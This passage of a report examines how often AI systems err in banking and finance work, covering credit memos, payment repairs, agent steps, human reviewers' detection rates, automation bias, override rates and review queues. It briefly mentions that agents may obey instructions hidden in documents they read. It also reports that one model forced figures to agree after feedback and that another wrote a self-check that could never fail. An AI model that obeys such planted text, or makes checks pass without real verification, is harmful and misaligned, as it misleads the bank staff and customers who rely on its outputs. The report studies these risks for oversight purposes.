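| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 50 | 1.3% | 47% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48 | 1.2% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53 | 1.2% | 47% | 41% |

The measured shares are lower because errors cluster in the same memos. Codex had the most wrong claims but the fewest memos with an error. Its memos with errors contained three wrong claims on average, compared with about one and a half for the other systems. A firm that discards any memo with an error would therefore prefer Codex, but a firm that publishes everything might not.

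These rates could be too low. The software marked another 5% to 11% of claims as impossible to settle from the documents, and some of those may be false. The paper still has blanks where the results of its audit of "verified" claims should be, so readers can't tell how many errors the software missed. When people reviewed 200 of the claims the software marked as contradicted, they agreed with it on 94%.

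One of the published memos, on the retailer Home Depot, contains an error of this kind. It gives the company's sales for the quarter as $39.7 billion and, in the same section, gives building-materials sales as $52.8 billion. Each number looks fine separately, but building-materials sales cannot exceed the company's total sales, so the second number is presumably for the full year.

The best figures for credit memos come from a pilot in a global bank. In *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), human graders found that 1.6% of the best model's sentences were unsupported by the permitted sources. If errors at that rate were independent, 62% of 60-sentence memos would contain at least one unsupported sentence. Clustering would lower that share. Some unsupported sentences may be true, because the measure also counts true statements from sources outside the permitted set. It does not count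 omissions, such as leaving out a borrower's largest debt.

### How errors add up over several steps

Errors compound across an agent's steps as they do across a memo's claims. If a task needs *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. When each step is 99% reliable, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a 50-step task about 61%. When each step is 95% reliable, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time.

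On the payment desk, a repair might involve reading the instruction, identifying the bank, finding its code and filling in the record. For 98% of repairs to be right, each of these four steps would have to be right about 99.5% of the time, so a 2% error rate is a fairly demanding assumption.

Steps in real workflows are not independent. Sometimes a later step exposes an earlier mistake, for instance when the model names a bank that does not exist and the lookup returns nothing. In other tasks, an early mistake makes every later result wrong. One of Poeltl and colleagues' spreadsheets models a company's finances over 3,653 consecutive days, and an expense missing from the first day's cash flow makes the cash balance wrong from then on.

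Agents also fail at steps that involve no finance. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) found that agents were limited less by mathematics than by finding the right files, logging in to tools and delivering the result in the right place. These failures are less worrying for unreviewed work, because a missing report is much easier to notice than a wrong one.

### Why a benchmark score is not a workflow's error rate

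A benchmark score measures one model, with one set of instructions and tools, on one collection of inputs. A bank's inputs may be harder than the benchmark's. Tumpati and colleagues, for example, used clean text, whereas real document bundles have missing pages and handwriting. A bank's inputs may also be easier, since Jin and colleagues point out that banks mostly process the same forms from the same counterparties, while researchers often choose varied or difficult cases.

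The software around the model also affects the result. Poeltl and colleagues found that the same model's pass rate varied widely between products, although its numerical accuracy varied much less. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark for investment research, found that the tools around a model affected performance as much as the model did. In a deployed workflow, format checks and confidence filters also remove some errors before they take effect, as the payment desk's filter does.

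Most scores also treat all errors as equal. A missing word in a supplier's address and a wrong account number each count as one wrong field, but only the wrong account number sends the payment to the wrong recipient. Two models with 98% accuracy could therefore cause very different losses. A low score can also make a model look more harmful than it is, because many of the failures in the spreadsheet tests would annoy a colleague without costing anyone money.

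### One fault, many payments

A model handles similar items in much the same way, so if it misreads one customer's payment template, it will probably misread most instructions on that template until someone finds out. Clerks tend to make different mistakes from one another, and a clerk who repeats a mistake has colleagues nearby who may notice. One person's mistake can still be expensive. Poeltl and colleagues recount that when Barclays bought assets of the failed bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, an unclear spreadsheet from a junior associate led it to buy 179 more than it intended.

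Suppose the desk's model misreads the template of a customer who sends 100 instructions a day, and the customer complains after three days. By then, one fault has caused 300 wrong payments. The desk's average error rate might not reveal the fault, because its 100 errors a day could be half of the desk's usual 200.

Two systems with the same average error rate can need very different safeguards, because one may spread its errors evenly while the other makes most of them on a single day. If the desk's errors were independent, the daily count would stay between about 160 and 240 on nearly every day. But a model that gets 1% of repairs wrong on 99 days and every repair wrong on the hundredth also has an average error rate of about 2%, and the bank would have 10,000 wrong payments to recover from that one day. A short trial would probably miss the bad day.

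Some evidence suggests that model failures repeat. Ali and colleagues cite an older test in which agents succeeded 60% of the time on one attempt, but on all of eight attempts only about 25% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be under 2%. The agents must have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, so rerunning a failed task is often a poor remedy.

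A change to the model can also suddenly introduce a new fault. A supplier's update may improve most answers but change how the model reads one kind of date, even if the bank changes nothing. Ali and colleagues therefore treat any change to the model, its instructions, its sources or its tools as a reason to repeat the evaluation.

Documents can cause errors, and some are written to do so. A language model receives its instructions and the document it is reading as the same kind of input, so an agent may follow instructions hidden in the document. Forged letters fool clerks too, but a trick that works on a model may work on every copy of it.

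The best-known example of a fast automated financial error did not involve generative AI. On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital began using new code to route customers' orders. According to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, a technician had failed to copy the code to one of eight servers. On that server, new orders triggered an old function that kept buying and selling because it no longer registered when an order was complete. In about 45 minutes Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

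Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff were watching for most of the incident, and they spread the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Human-on-the-loop control limits losses only if the people monitoring the system can find the fault, or at least stop everything, faster than the damage grows. If a model sends a few hundred payments to plausible but wrong accounts, people might not notice for days, whereas Knight's fault was conspicuous once trading began.

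### Lowering the error rate without a reviewer

Tumpati and colleagues found that models often wrote usable accounting entries but added them up wrongly. When DeepSeek Chat calculated balance sheets itself, 7% were right, compared with 47% when ordinary ledger software calculated them from the same entries.

Showing three models where their balance sheets disagreed with their own entries, and letting them revise once, raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points. But it also made the models worse at reporting contradictory documents. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on that task fell by 52 points, apparently because the feedback led it to make the numbers agree. Such feedback is therefore safest where something else checks the documents for contradictions. The workflow also has to run the calculation itself, since models given access to a calculator rarely used it.

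Checks that a model writes for itself are weaker than checks someone else writes in advance. In one of Poeltl and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra set a forecast to the average of the past five years and then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years. An average always lies in that range, so the check could not fail. A check written in advance, such as "no product line may exceed total sales", would have caught the Home Depot error.

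**Retrieval with source checks.** Retrieval means finding relevant documents and giving them to the model with the task. A source check then tests whether each statement cites one of them and whether the cited passage supports it. Torres and colleagues report that tying the model to retrieved evidence reduced wrong figures and invented policies in their work on alerts. In their best version, 98% of citations were valid, but the evidence supported only 88% of claims. Confirming that a citation exists is much easier than confirming that it supports the claim. The credit-memo pilot also reached 88% on citations, under a lenient rule that accepted a citation if the paragraph used any part of the cited passage.

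A second model can check the finished text for errors, although the available results are old. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors in 973 mostly Chinese financial documents. Only 28% of the reasoning errors that GPT-4o reported were real. Current models may do far better, but a checker with that many false alarms would add to reviewers' work instead of reducing it.

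*Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2026) describes HUMBR, a method Meta uses to turn regulations into specifications for its engineers. Four models each write four versions at different levels of randomness. Software compares the versions by meaning and shared wording, then picks the one most similar to the rest. If even that version falls below a set level of agreement, the system marks the case as ambiguous.

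Two legal experts compared HUMBR's outputs with lawyers' drafts blind and preferred HUMBR's in 30 of 37 cases. This probably overstates its advantage, because the researchers kept only cases on which both experts agreed, and the experts saw isolated extracts. Lawyers usually define a term once for a whole document, so their extracts seemed to have gaps. HUMBR contradicted the source less often than the lawyers did (2.5% of cases against 4.7%), but it had about twice as many uncited references (25% against 12%). Only 44.5% of its outputs had no faults. Meta kept human sign-off, and its experts review and edit every draft, so the deployment is not evidence that consensus makes it safe to release outputs without review.

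Consensus helps most when the versions fail independently. If *K* models each write *M* versions, and errors from the same model have correlation *ρ*, the versions are equivalent to *KM* / (1 + (*M* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With four models, four versions each and a correlation of 0.5, the 16 versions are equivalent to 6.4 independent ones. In an example from Fang and colleagues with a 10% error rate per version and a 70% agreement threshold, the chance of a confident wrong answer is about 1 in 100 million if all errors are independent, and about 1 in 10,000 if errors from the same model have a correlation of 0.5.

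Even the second figure assumes that different models err independently, which is doubtful. In one of Poeltl and colleagues' tasks, seven of the 20 agents misread the question in the same way and answered $933.6 million instead of $26.4 million. Adding more models does little to correct a mistake that most of them share.

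## How well do human reviewers catch the errors?

The payment desk assumes that reviewers notice and correct 70% of wrong repairs. In experiments with deliberate errors, people caught from under a third to over 90% of them, depending mostly on the type of error. People are fairly good at spotting a value that conflicts with a document in front of them, but they often miss a plausible value when they would have to work out why it is wrong.

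### Visible errors and errors of judgment

In *Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research note, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five credit decisions that a lender had made with a simple algorithm. Participants saw each applicant's profile, the decision and an explanation, and they earned money for correct answers. Three decisions were wrong. In one, the algorithm used a record of debt collection that did not appear in the applicant's profile, and 92% of the comparison group challenged it. In another, the algorithm rejected someone who earned £180,000 because of a single factor, and 77% challenged it. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000, and only 51% challenged it. Few participants challenged the two correct decisions, so the 51% does not just reflect guessing. The participants were consumers, however, and loan officers might do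 better.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found similar results with company reports. In the study, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in the reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Workers caught most of the wrong digits but fewer than a third of the figures that broke the rules on what to count, even though every screen showed those rules.

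Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often.

| Error | Who checked | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data about a credit applicant | UK adults (Belton and colleagues) | 92% |
| Wrong digits in a company figure | Online workers (Beck and colleagues) | 82% |
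| Figure from the wrong year or category | Online workers (Beck and colleagues) | 77% |
| Credit decision that relied on one factor | UK adults (Belton and colleagues) | 77% |
| Rating wrong by four points | Teaching experts (*EduPanel*) | 55% |
| Credit decision that ignored income | UK adults (Belton and colleagues) | 51% |
| Figure that broke the counting rules | Online workers (Beck and colleagues) | 31% |
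| Rating wrong by two points | Teaching experts (*EduPanel*) | 29% |

On the payment desk, a misread digit resembles the easier errors near the top, because the reviewer can compare the account number with the instruction. A valid account that belongs to the wrong supplier is closer to the harder errors at the bottom. Ordinary software already catches many garbled values, so the errors that reach a reviewer may be mostly hard ones, and 70% could be too high.

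### Professionals also reject good advice

Reviewers can trust a model too little as well as too much. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2023), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed in an earlier task. One group had no AI, a second received grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received grades from a "generic" model that used both. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned that the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

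The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, and the generic model replaced it with a preference for men, so human oversight did not stop the discrimination. Even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the grades. The experiment used older predictive models and artificial tasks, but it shows that people can adopt a model's bias even while rejecting much of its advice.

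Auditors also sometimes give sound advice too little weight. Gies Business (2026), the business school of the University of Illinois, reports two experiments in which auditors did this when a specialist had relied on AI and the auditors felt their own AI skills were inadequate. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes what appears to be the same research. The client had proposed an aggressive discount rate for a valuation, and the specialist warned about it in every version of the experiment. Only the specialist's reliance on AI varied. An auditor who gives that warning too little weight is more likely to accept the client's rate.

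Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie studied accountants who use generative AI. Stanford's business school reports that senior accountants tended to step in when the system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept outputs even when the system had flagged them as uncertain. An error can therefore get through even when the system flags it for review. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) reports that, in a small pilot experiment from the same research, people with AI help categorised transactions faster and more accurately than people without it.

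### When a reviewer makes the result worse

The accountants' pilot compared people with and without AI, but a firm deciding whether to add a human reviewer needs to know how the model performs with a reviewer and on its own.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured differences in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples. It found that people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that the result depended on who was stronger. The combination did better than people alone by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

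Most of those experiments used older AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same researchers, covers generative AI and uses AI agents to search for papers and extract data. Its October 2026 run included 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure rests on less data. The studies also mix measures of accuracy, speed and creative quality, and in many of them people worked with the AI from the start, whereas a payment reviewer approves a finished output.

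At the payment desk, a reviewer could introduce more errors than they correct. A reviewer who checks all 10,000 repairs and detects 70% of the 200 wrong ones corrects 140 errors. If they also wrongly change more than 140 of the 9,800 correct repairs, or about 1.4%, the desk ends up with more wrong repairs than it would have had without a reviewer. This threshold falls as the model gets more accurate, because there are fewer errors to correct. The experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with 10% of correct outputs, which here would be 980 repairs. In practice, a doubtful reviewer would often phone the customer instead of changing the payment, which takes time but does not create an error.

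### Why people miss errors

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, was well known in aviation before language models existed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulator with reliable instruments. Some also had an automated aid that usually alerted them to events. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the instruments.

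Reviewers can start to skim after a long run of correct outputs. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each repair sees 20 an hour, so at a 2% error rate a wrong one comes up about every two and a half hours. Each correct repair makes the next full check seem less worthwhile. A reviewer who skims misses some errors and never hears about most of them, so the model seems even better than it is. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found evidence for the first part of this loop in a flight simulation. People caught about a third of an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability varied. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one.

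It probably takes more than a few good outputs to change how reviewers judge later ones. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and this had no effect on how people judged the next seven.

Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If payment review works the same way, the desk's reviewers would catch a larger share of the errors in the flagged pile, where 8% of repairs are wrong, than in the full pile, where 2% are.

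Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number or answer one has already seen. A reviewer who opens the Hansen Marine instruction and the proposed bank code together tends to check whether the code is plausible, and many wrong codes are plausible. If reviewers see only the instruction, they have to find the code themselves and may discover that two banks are possible. In an experiment cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave wrong readings of mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Earlier research summarised by Beck and colleagues found that anchoring also gets stronger when people have little time, so cutting a reviewer's three minutes to one may reduce accuracy more than one would expect.

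Reviewers can judge the same answer differently depending on who they think produced it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,300 teachers identical student work with a wrong grade, labeled as coming from either AI or another teacher. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when grades were unfairly harsh, the gap in fairness was 22% larger under the AI label.

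Reviewers can also miss errors because the text is fluent, and a flawed credit memo can read as smoothly as a sound one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that fluent and persuasive text makes automation bias more dangerous. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on about 65% of the answers that the model had worded with certainty.

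Small amounts of extra work in the approval screen also affect reviewers' decisions. Beck and colleagues required half of their workers to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. Those workers rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so overall accuracy barely changed. On a payment desk, though, approving often takes one click and rejecting requires a form, which pushes reviewers toward wrongly approving payments, the more dangerous error.

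Loss of skill is slower and harder to measure. Someone who used to repair payments by hand knows which customers have two accounts and which templates cause trouble. After several years of approving a model's repairs, that person may have forgotten, and a new reviewer may never learn. Seethamraju and Hecimovic studied this worry in audit firms, which said they were responding by controlling the use of AI tools and giving junior auditors more training. The study was qualitative, so it didn't measure how much skill auditors have lost.

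### What explanations do to detection

In Belton and colleagues' experiment, reviewers often caught fewer mistakes when they were shown the model's reasoning, which many firms provide to help them catch more. The comparison group had only a description of the available data. Other groups also learned which factors the algorithm had used, and one saw its exact decision rule. In the group that saw the rule, 59% challenged the overreliance on one factor, compared with 77% in the comparison group, and 31% noticed the ignored income, compared with 51%. Participants nonetheless felt slightly more confident in their ability to challenge a decision.

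The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Extra information gives people more to read, so the error stands out less. A stated rule may also lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it rather than whether the rule makes sense. Some explanations did help slightly with the incorrect data, where participants only had to compare two records.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online raters judged whether 280 sentences from a language model were true. These were sentences about which a separate AI fact-checker had low confidence. Without help, raters were right 69.3% of the time. Some raters saw the fact-checker's full output, including its reasoning and verdict. When the verdict was right, this raised accuracy from 71% to about 85%. When it was wrong, they did worse than raters with no help, and the two effects roughly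 cancelled out.

Overall accuracy rose to 73.3% when raters saw only the search results and the quoted source passages. Their accuracy improved in cases where the hidden verdict was right and did not fall in cases where it was wrong. An approval screen for the Hansen payment could likewise show the original instruction and the last few payments to Hansen, without the model's argument for its choice.

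*AutoAnalysis* seems to contradict this, since the AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave an explanation. This may partly be because the two findings are about different outcomes. If a model is usually right, a persuasive explanation raises average accuracy by getting people to agree with it, but also makes them worse at catching its mistakes. The meta-analysis also shows only a correlation, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

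Explanations can also help reviewers who have other information to check them against. In a field experiment at an Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* found that loan evaluators made better decisions when they had both extensive information and the model's explanation. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes another loan experiment, in which evaluators improved decisions by overriding the algorithm when its rationale looked inconsistent with itself or with the case. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse. A credit reviewer can use the model's reasoning to find contradictions when the borrower's accounts are open, but a reviewer who has only the memo mostly sees the case for its conclusion.

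### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Reviewers who commit to an answer before they see the model's cannot be anchored by it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. However, it loses much of the time saved, because the reviewer does the task from scratch. The desk might reserve this method for large payments, or ask the reviewer to choose only the bank before showing the model's full repair. Lighter prompts to reflect are less certain to work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several on people checking AI-written drafts, and some of the differences in how often people missed planted errors were too small to distinguish from chance.

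In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who received a warning later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who received none. These figures depend on what people remembered, so they are weaker evidence than a count of errors caught. Beck and colleagues offered half their workers a bonus for finishing in the top tenth for accuracy, but it made no meaningful difference. This may be because the bonus was only £0.75, or because people who don't understand a rule can't apply it, however much they want to.

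**Choosing reviewers.** Beck and colleagues found that attitudes to AI predicted reviewers' accuracy better than demographic traits did. Sceptics missed fewer errors than enthusiasts but also rejected more correct figures. A bank could reasonably include people on its review desk who did not champion the model.

**Smaller queues and rotation.** In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching a clock hand for rare double jumps caught fewer of them after the first half hour. This finding is the usual argument for short shifts. Removing safe items from the queue should also help, because errors then make up a larger share of what remains. Both ideas are plausible for payments, but the evidence comes from simple visual tasks. Rotation also has a drawback, because a reviewer who changes desks every month has little time to get to know the customers.

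**A second reviewer.** Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91% if they missed errors independently. On the full pile, that would cut missed errors from 60 to 18. But both will probably struggle with the same items. If half the errors are easy, with a 95% detection rate, and half are hard, with a 45% rate, the average is still 70%, but the second reviewer cuts the misses only to about 30. The gain shrinks further if the second reviewer checks less carefully after seeing that the first approved the item.

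Having several people vote improves accuracy. On the 1,918 sentences that Jain and colleagues studied, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes were right 80.6% of the time. The majority votes required more than five ratings per sentence on average, which would be expensive for routine payments.

Aids that help new reviewers can also stop helping as the reviewers gain experience, so the review screen may need to change. When Jain and colleagues repeated the work with more practiced raters, unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, the source passages no longer helped, and the fact-checker's full output with its confidence score made raters significantly worse.

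### Where reviewers add the most

Reviewers are most useful when they have information that the model lacks. For example, a payment clerk may remember that Hansen Marine phoned last week to say it was changing banks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied loan officers at a company that lends to small businesses. The officers saw an AI recommendation and then made the final decision. They added more to profits when they collected and used more soft information, which doesn't fit neatly into a form, such as an impression of how the owner runs the business. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

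Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found a similar pattern among radiologists. Contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but AI predictions, on average, did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. The researchers conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either the AI or a person, and rarely to a person with AI help.

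Human reviewers are also good at handling unusual cases. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was 87.7% accurate overall, better than the human raters. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was low, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised total accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters also saw the source passages. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, which may slightly inflate the result. Still, it is direct evidence that selective review can be more accurate than either full automation or full human review, at least when the confidence score works.

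A reviewer's corrections can also improve later outputs. Each repair that a reviewer corrects becomes a labelled example, which the bank can use to train a better confidence score or to write a new check for a template that causes errors. This works only if the labels are right. Beck and colleagues warn that when reviewers accept a model's mistakes, those mistakes can enter the next model's training data.

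### Reading the override rate

Banks often track the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects. A low rate may mean that the model is good, or that the reviewer is inattentive. If the model's error rate is *e*, the reviewer's detection rate is *d*, and the reviewer wrongly changes a share *f* of correct outputs, the override rate is

*e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

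If *f* is zero, the desk's override rate is 2% × 70%, or 1.4%. A model that is wrong 7% of the time would give the same rate if its reviewer caught only 20% of its errors. A high rate is no easier to interpret. If the desk's reviewers had the detection and false-alarm rates from *EduPanel* and overrode the model every time they disagreed with it, the override rate would be nearly 11%, and more than nine in ten of those overrides would change a correct repair.

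The bank can distinguish these cases by deliberately inserting wrong repairs into the queue and recording which ones the reviewer catches. This gives a direct estimate of *d*. The table assumes that *f* is zero, but the bank can estimate it by having someone else check the overrides.

| | Attentive reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate on real repairs | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Planted errors caught | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
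| Implied error rate of the model | 2% | 7% |
| Wrong repairs approved per 10,000 | 60 | 560 |

Airports use the same method, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. For payments, the software must withdraw every planted repair after review, including those the reviewer approved, or the test will send money to the wrong account.

The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. A bank that planted only wrong digits might measure a detection rate of around 80% and never learn that its reviewers miss most payments to the wrong supplier. It is therefore best to plant copies of errors the model has made, and to report the detection rate separately for each type.

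Small tests measure detection rates imprecisely. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 57% to 83%. With 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 64% to 76%. Reviewers may also be more alert during a test because planting makes errors more common and they know that someone is checking their work. If so, that is a benefit, but the measured rate applies only while the planting continues.

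## How much delay does human review add?

Human review delays every item that goes through it, including the correct ones. The delay consists of model time (how long the model takes to produce the output), waiting time (how long the output sits in a queue) and review time (how long a person spends on it). On a payment desk, the model might take a few seconds and the reviewer three minutes. Waiting time could range from nothing to a whole weekend, depending mostly on staffing.

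### Where the time goes

In many processes, waiting takes up most of the total time. In *Why am I Waiting?*, Lashkevich, Milani and colleagues (2022) analysed records of 225 jobs at a manufacturer and found that work filled only about 7% of the time. Staff being off shift caused 57% of the waiting, holding jobs back to process them in batches caused 22%, and staff being busy with earlier jobs caused only 4%. The off-shift figure may be too high, because in tests the analysis software sometimes attributed delays to working hours when they had other causes. Delays at a manufacturer may also differ from those at a bank, though many bank desks close at night too.

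Waiting for the customer also delays loan applications. *Process mining on the loan application process of a Dutch Financial Institute* (Blevi, Delporte and Robbrecht, 2017) covers applications made in 2016, before generative AI. The average application took about 22 days, and for half of that time the bank was waiting for the customer. The other half was the bank's processing time, which includes periods when nobody touched the file because the researchers measured the gaps between recorded events. A model that drafted the credit memo instantly would have shortened only part of the bank's 11 days. It might have saved more time by spotting missing documents at the start, since staff had to call about incomplete files in 48% of cases.

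### Why waits rise so steeply

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models human review of AI outputs as a single queue, using a standard formula. The mean wait is the mean review time per item, multiplied by one factor for how much that time varies and another for congestion. If reviewers are busy a share *u* of the time, the congestion factor is *u* / (1 − *u*). It is 1 when they are busy 50% of the time, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%.

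The factor rises like this because reviewers cannot save idle time for later. If no payments arrive for ten minutes, that time is lost, and six payments that then arrive together still have to queue. A reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has only three spare minutes an hour to clear a backlog.

On the payment desk, several reviewers share one queue. Reviewing all 10,000 repairs at three minutes each takes 500 staff hours, and reviewing only the 2,000 flagged ones takes 100. Over an eight-hour day, the flagged repairs keep an average of 12.5 reviewers busy. Suppose that they arrive at random and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The usual formula for this case, called Erlang C, gives

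mean wait = chance that every reviewer is busy × mean review time / (number of reviewers − 12.5).

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Chance that a repair has to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Over capacity | – | Grows all day |
| 13 | 96% | 85% | 5.1 minutes |
| 14 | 89% | 59% | 1.2 minutes |
| 15 | 83% | 40% | 0.5 minutes |
| 16 | 78% | 26% | 0.2 minutes |

Twelve reviewers can handle 240 repairs an hour, but 250 arrive, so on average at least 80 remain at the end of the day. Thirteen can keep up, though about 7% of repairs wait more than 15 minutes. Going from 13 reviewers to 15 cuts the mean wait by about 90%.

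A desk of thirteen reviewers also has almost no spare capacity. If the filter flagged 5% more repairs, perhaps because a supplier's update slightly lowered the confidence scores, 262.5 would arrive each hour and the desk could review only 260.

About 66 reviewers could check all 10,000 repairs with the same half-minute wait, so the obstacle to reviewing everything is the cost of staff rather than delay. The reviewers could be busy 95% of the time instead of 83% without lengthening the wait, because random peaks matter less in a large team.

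Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005) compared this kind of model with a year of call records from an Israeli bank in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*. Calls did arrive more or less at random once the researchers allowed for busier and quieter times of day. Payments probably arrive less regularly, because companies often send many in one file.

The same paper gives a correction for review times that are not exponential. If every review took exactly three minutes, the mean wait with 13 reviewers would halve to about 2.5 minutes. If a few long phone calls raised the standard deviation to about five minutes while the average stayed at three, the wait would double to about ten minutes. Erlang C also assumes the queue has had time to settle, so a desk that starts each morning with an empty queue would average less than 5.1 minutes.

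### When reviewers rush

A long queue can reduce the quality of review as well as delay it. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the reviewer weighs the risk in one output against the delay that checking it causes for all the others. When risky outputs become more common, the queue gets longer and the reviewer becomes less willing to check. In their example, the perceived risk at which the reviewer checks an output rises from about 11% to 33%. These figures are calculated for a rational reviewer rather than observed in real ones.

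Real employees sometimes find ways to relieve the pressure. At the Israeli bank, some call-centre staff hung up on customers to get extra rest. Calls shorter than ten seconds fell from 7% of the total to 2% after the bank addressed the problem. Brown and colleagues note that targets overemphasising short calls often cause such behaviour. A payment reviewer under similar pressure can click "approve" without checking the payment, so a short queue does not prove that a desk has enough staff.

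*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that when outputs arrive much faster than people can check them, approval is still formally required but is no longer a real decision. One remedy, proposed in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), is to cap the work that reaches reviewers in each period. This protects the time spent on each review, but work above the cap still has to wait or go back to the sender.

A faster model may not shorten the queue, because errors that slip past review come back later as extra work. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour to review, plus a 15% chance of rework that averages more than two hours, so the overall mean is 51 minutes. If the manual team is busy half the time, their formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. Including the work itself, both totals are about 93 minutes,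 so AI saves no time overall. It shortens the wait only when the manual team is busy more than about 76% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and a better model that required less rework would shorten the times with AI.

### Nights and weekends

The half-minute wait with 15 reviewers applies when every repair arrives during working hours. The table compares other arrival patterns for the same 2,000 repairs, each with 120 staff hours a day.

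| When repairs arrive | Reviewers | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| All during the eight-hour day | 15, day shift | 0.5 minutes |
| 90% during the day, 10% overnight | 15, day shift | Almost an hour |
| Evenly over 24 hours | 15, day shift | 7.4 hours |
| Evenly over 24 hours | 5 at all times | 2.2 minutes |

Even a small share of overnight arrivals accounts for most of the average wait, because each one waits about eight hours for the desk to open and then joins a morning backlog. Adding day staff would reduce only the backlog. Scheduling the same staff hours to match arrivals cuts the wait from 7.4 hours to about two minutes. Without weekend cover, a repair flagged at 5 p.m. on Friday waits 64 hours, until the desk opens at 9 a.m. on Monday.

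### Which deadlines leave time for approval

**Instant payments.** The European Union's Instant Payments Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), requires the money to reach the recipient's account within ten seconds after the sender's bank receives the order. If the sender's bank gets no confirmation in that time, it must immediately restore the sender's account. A three-minute review takes 18 times as long as this limit.

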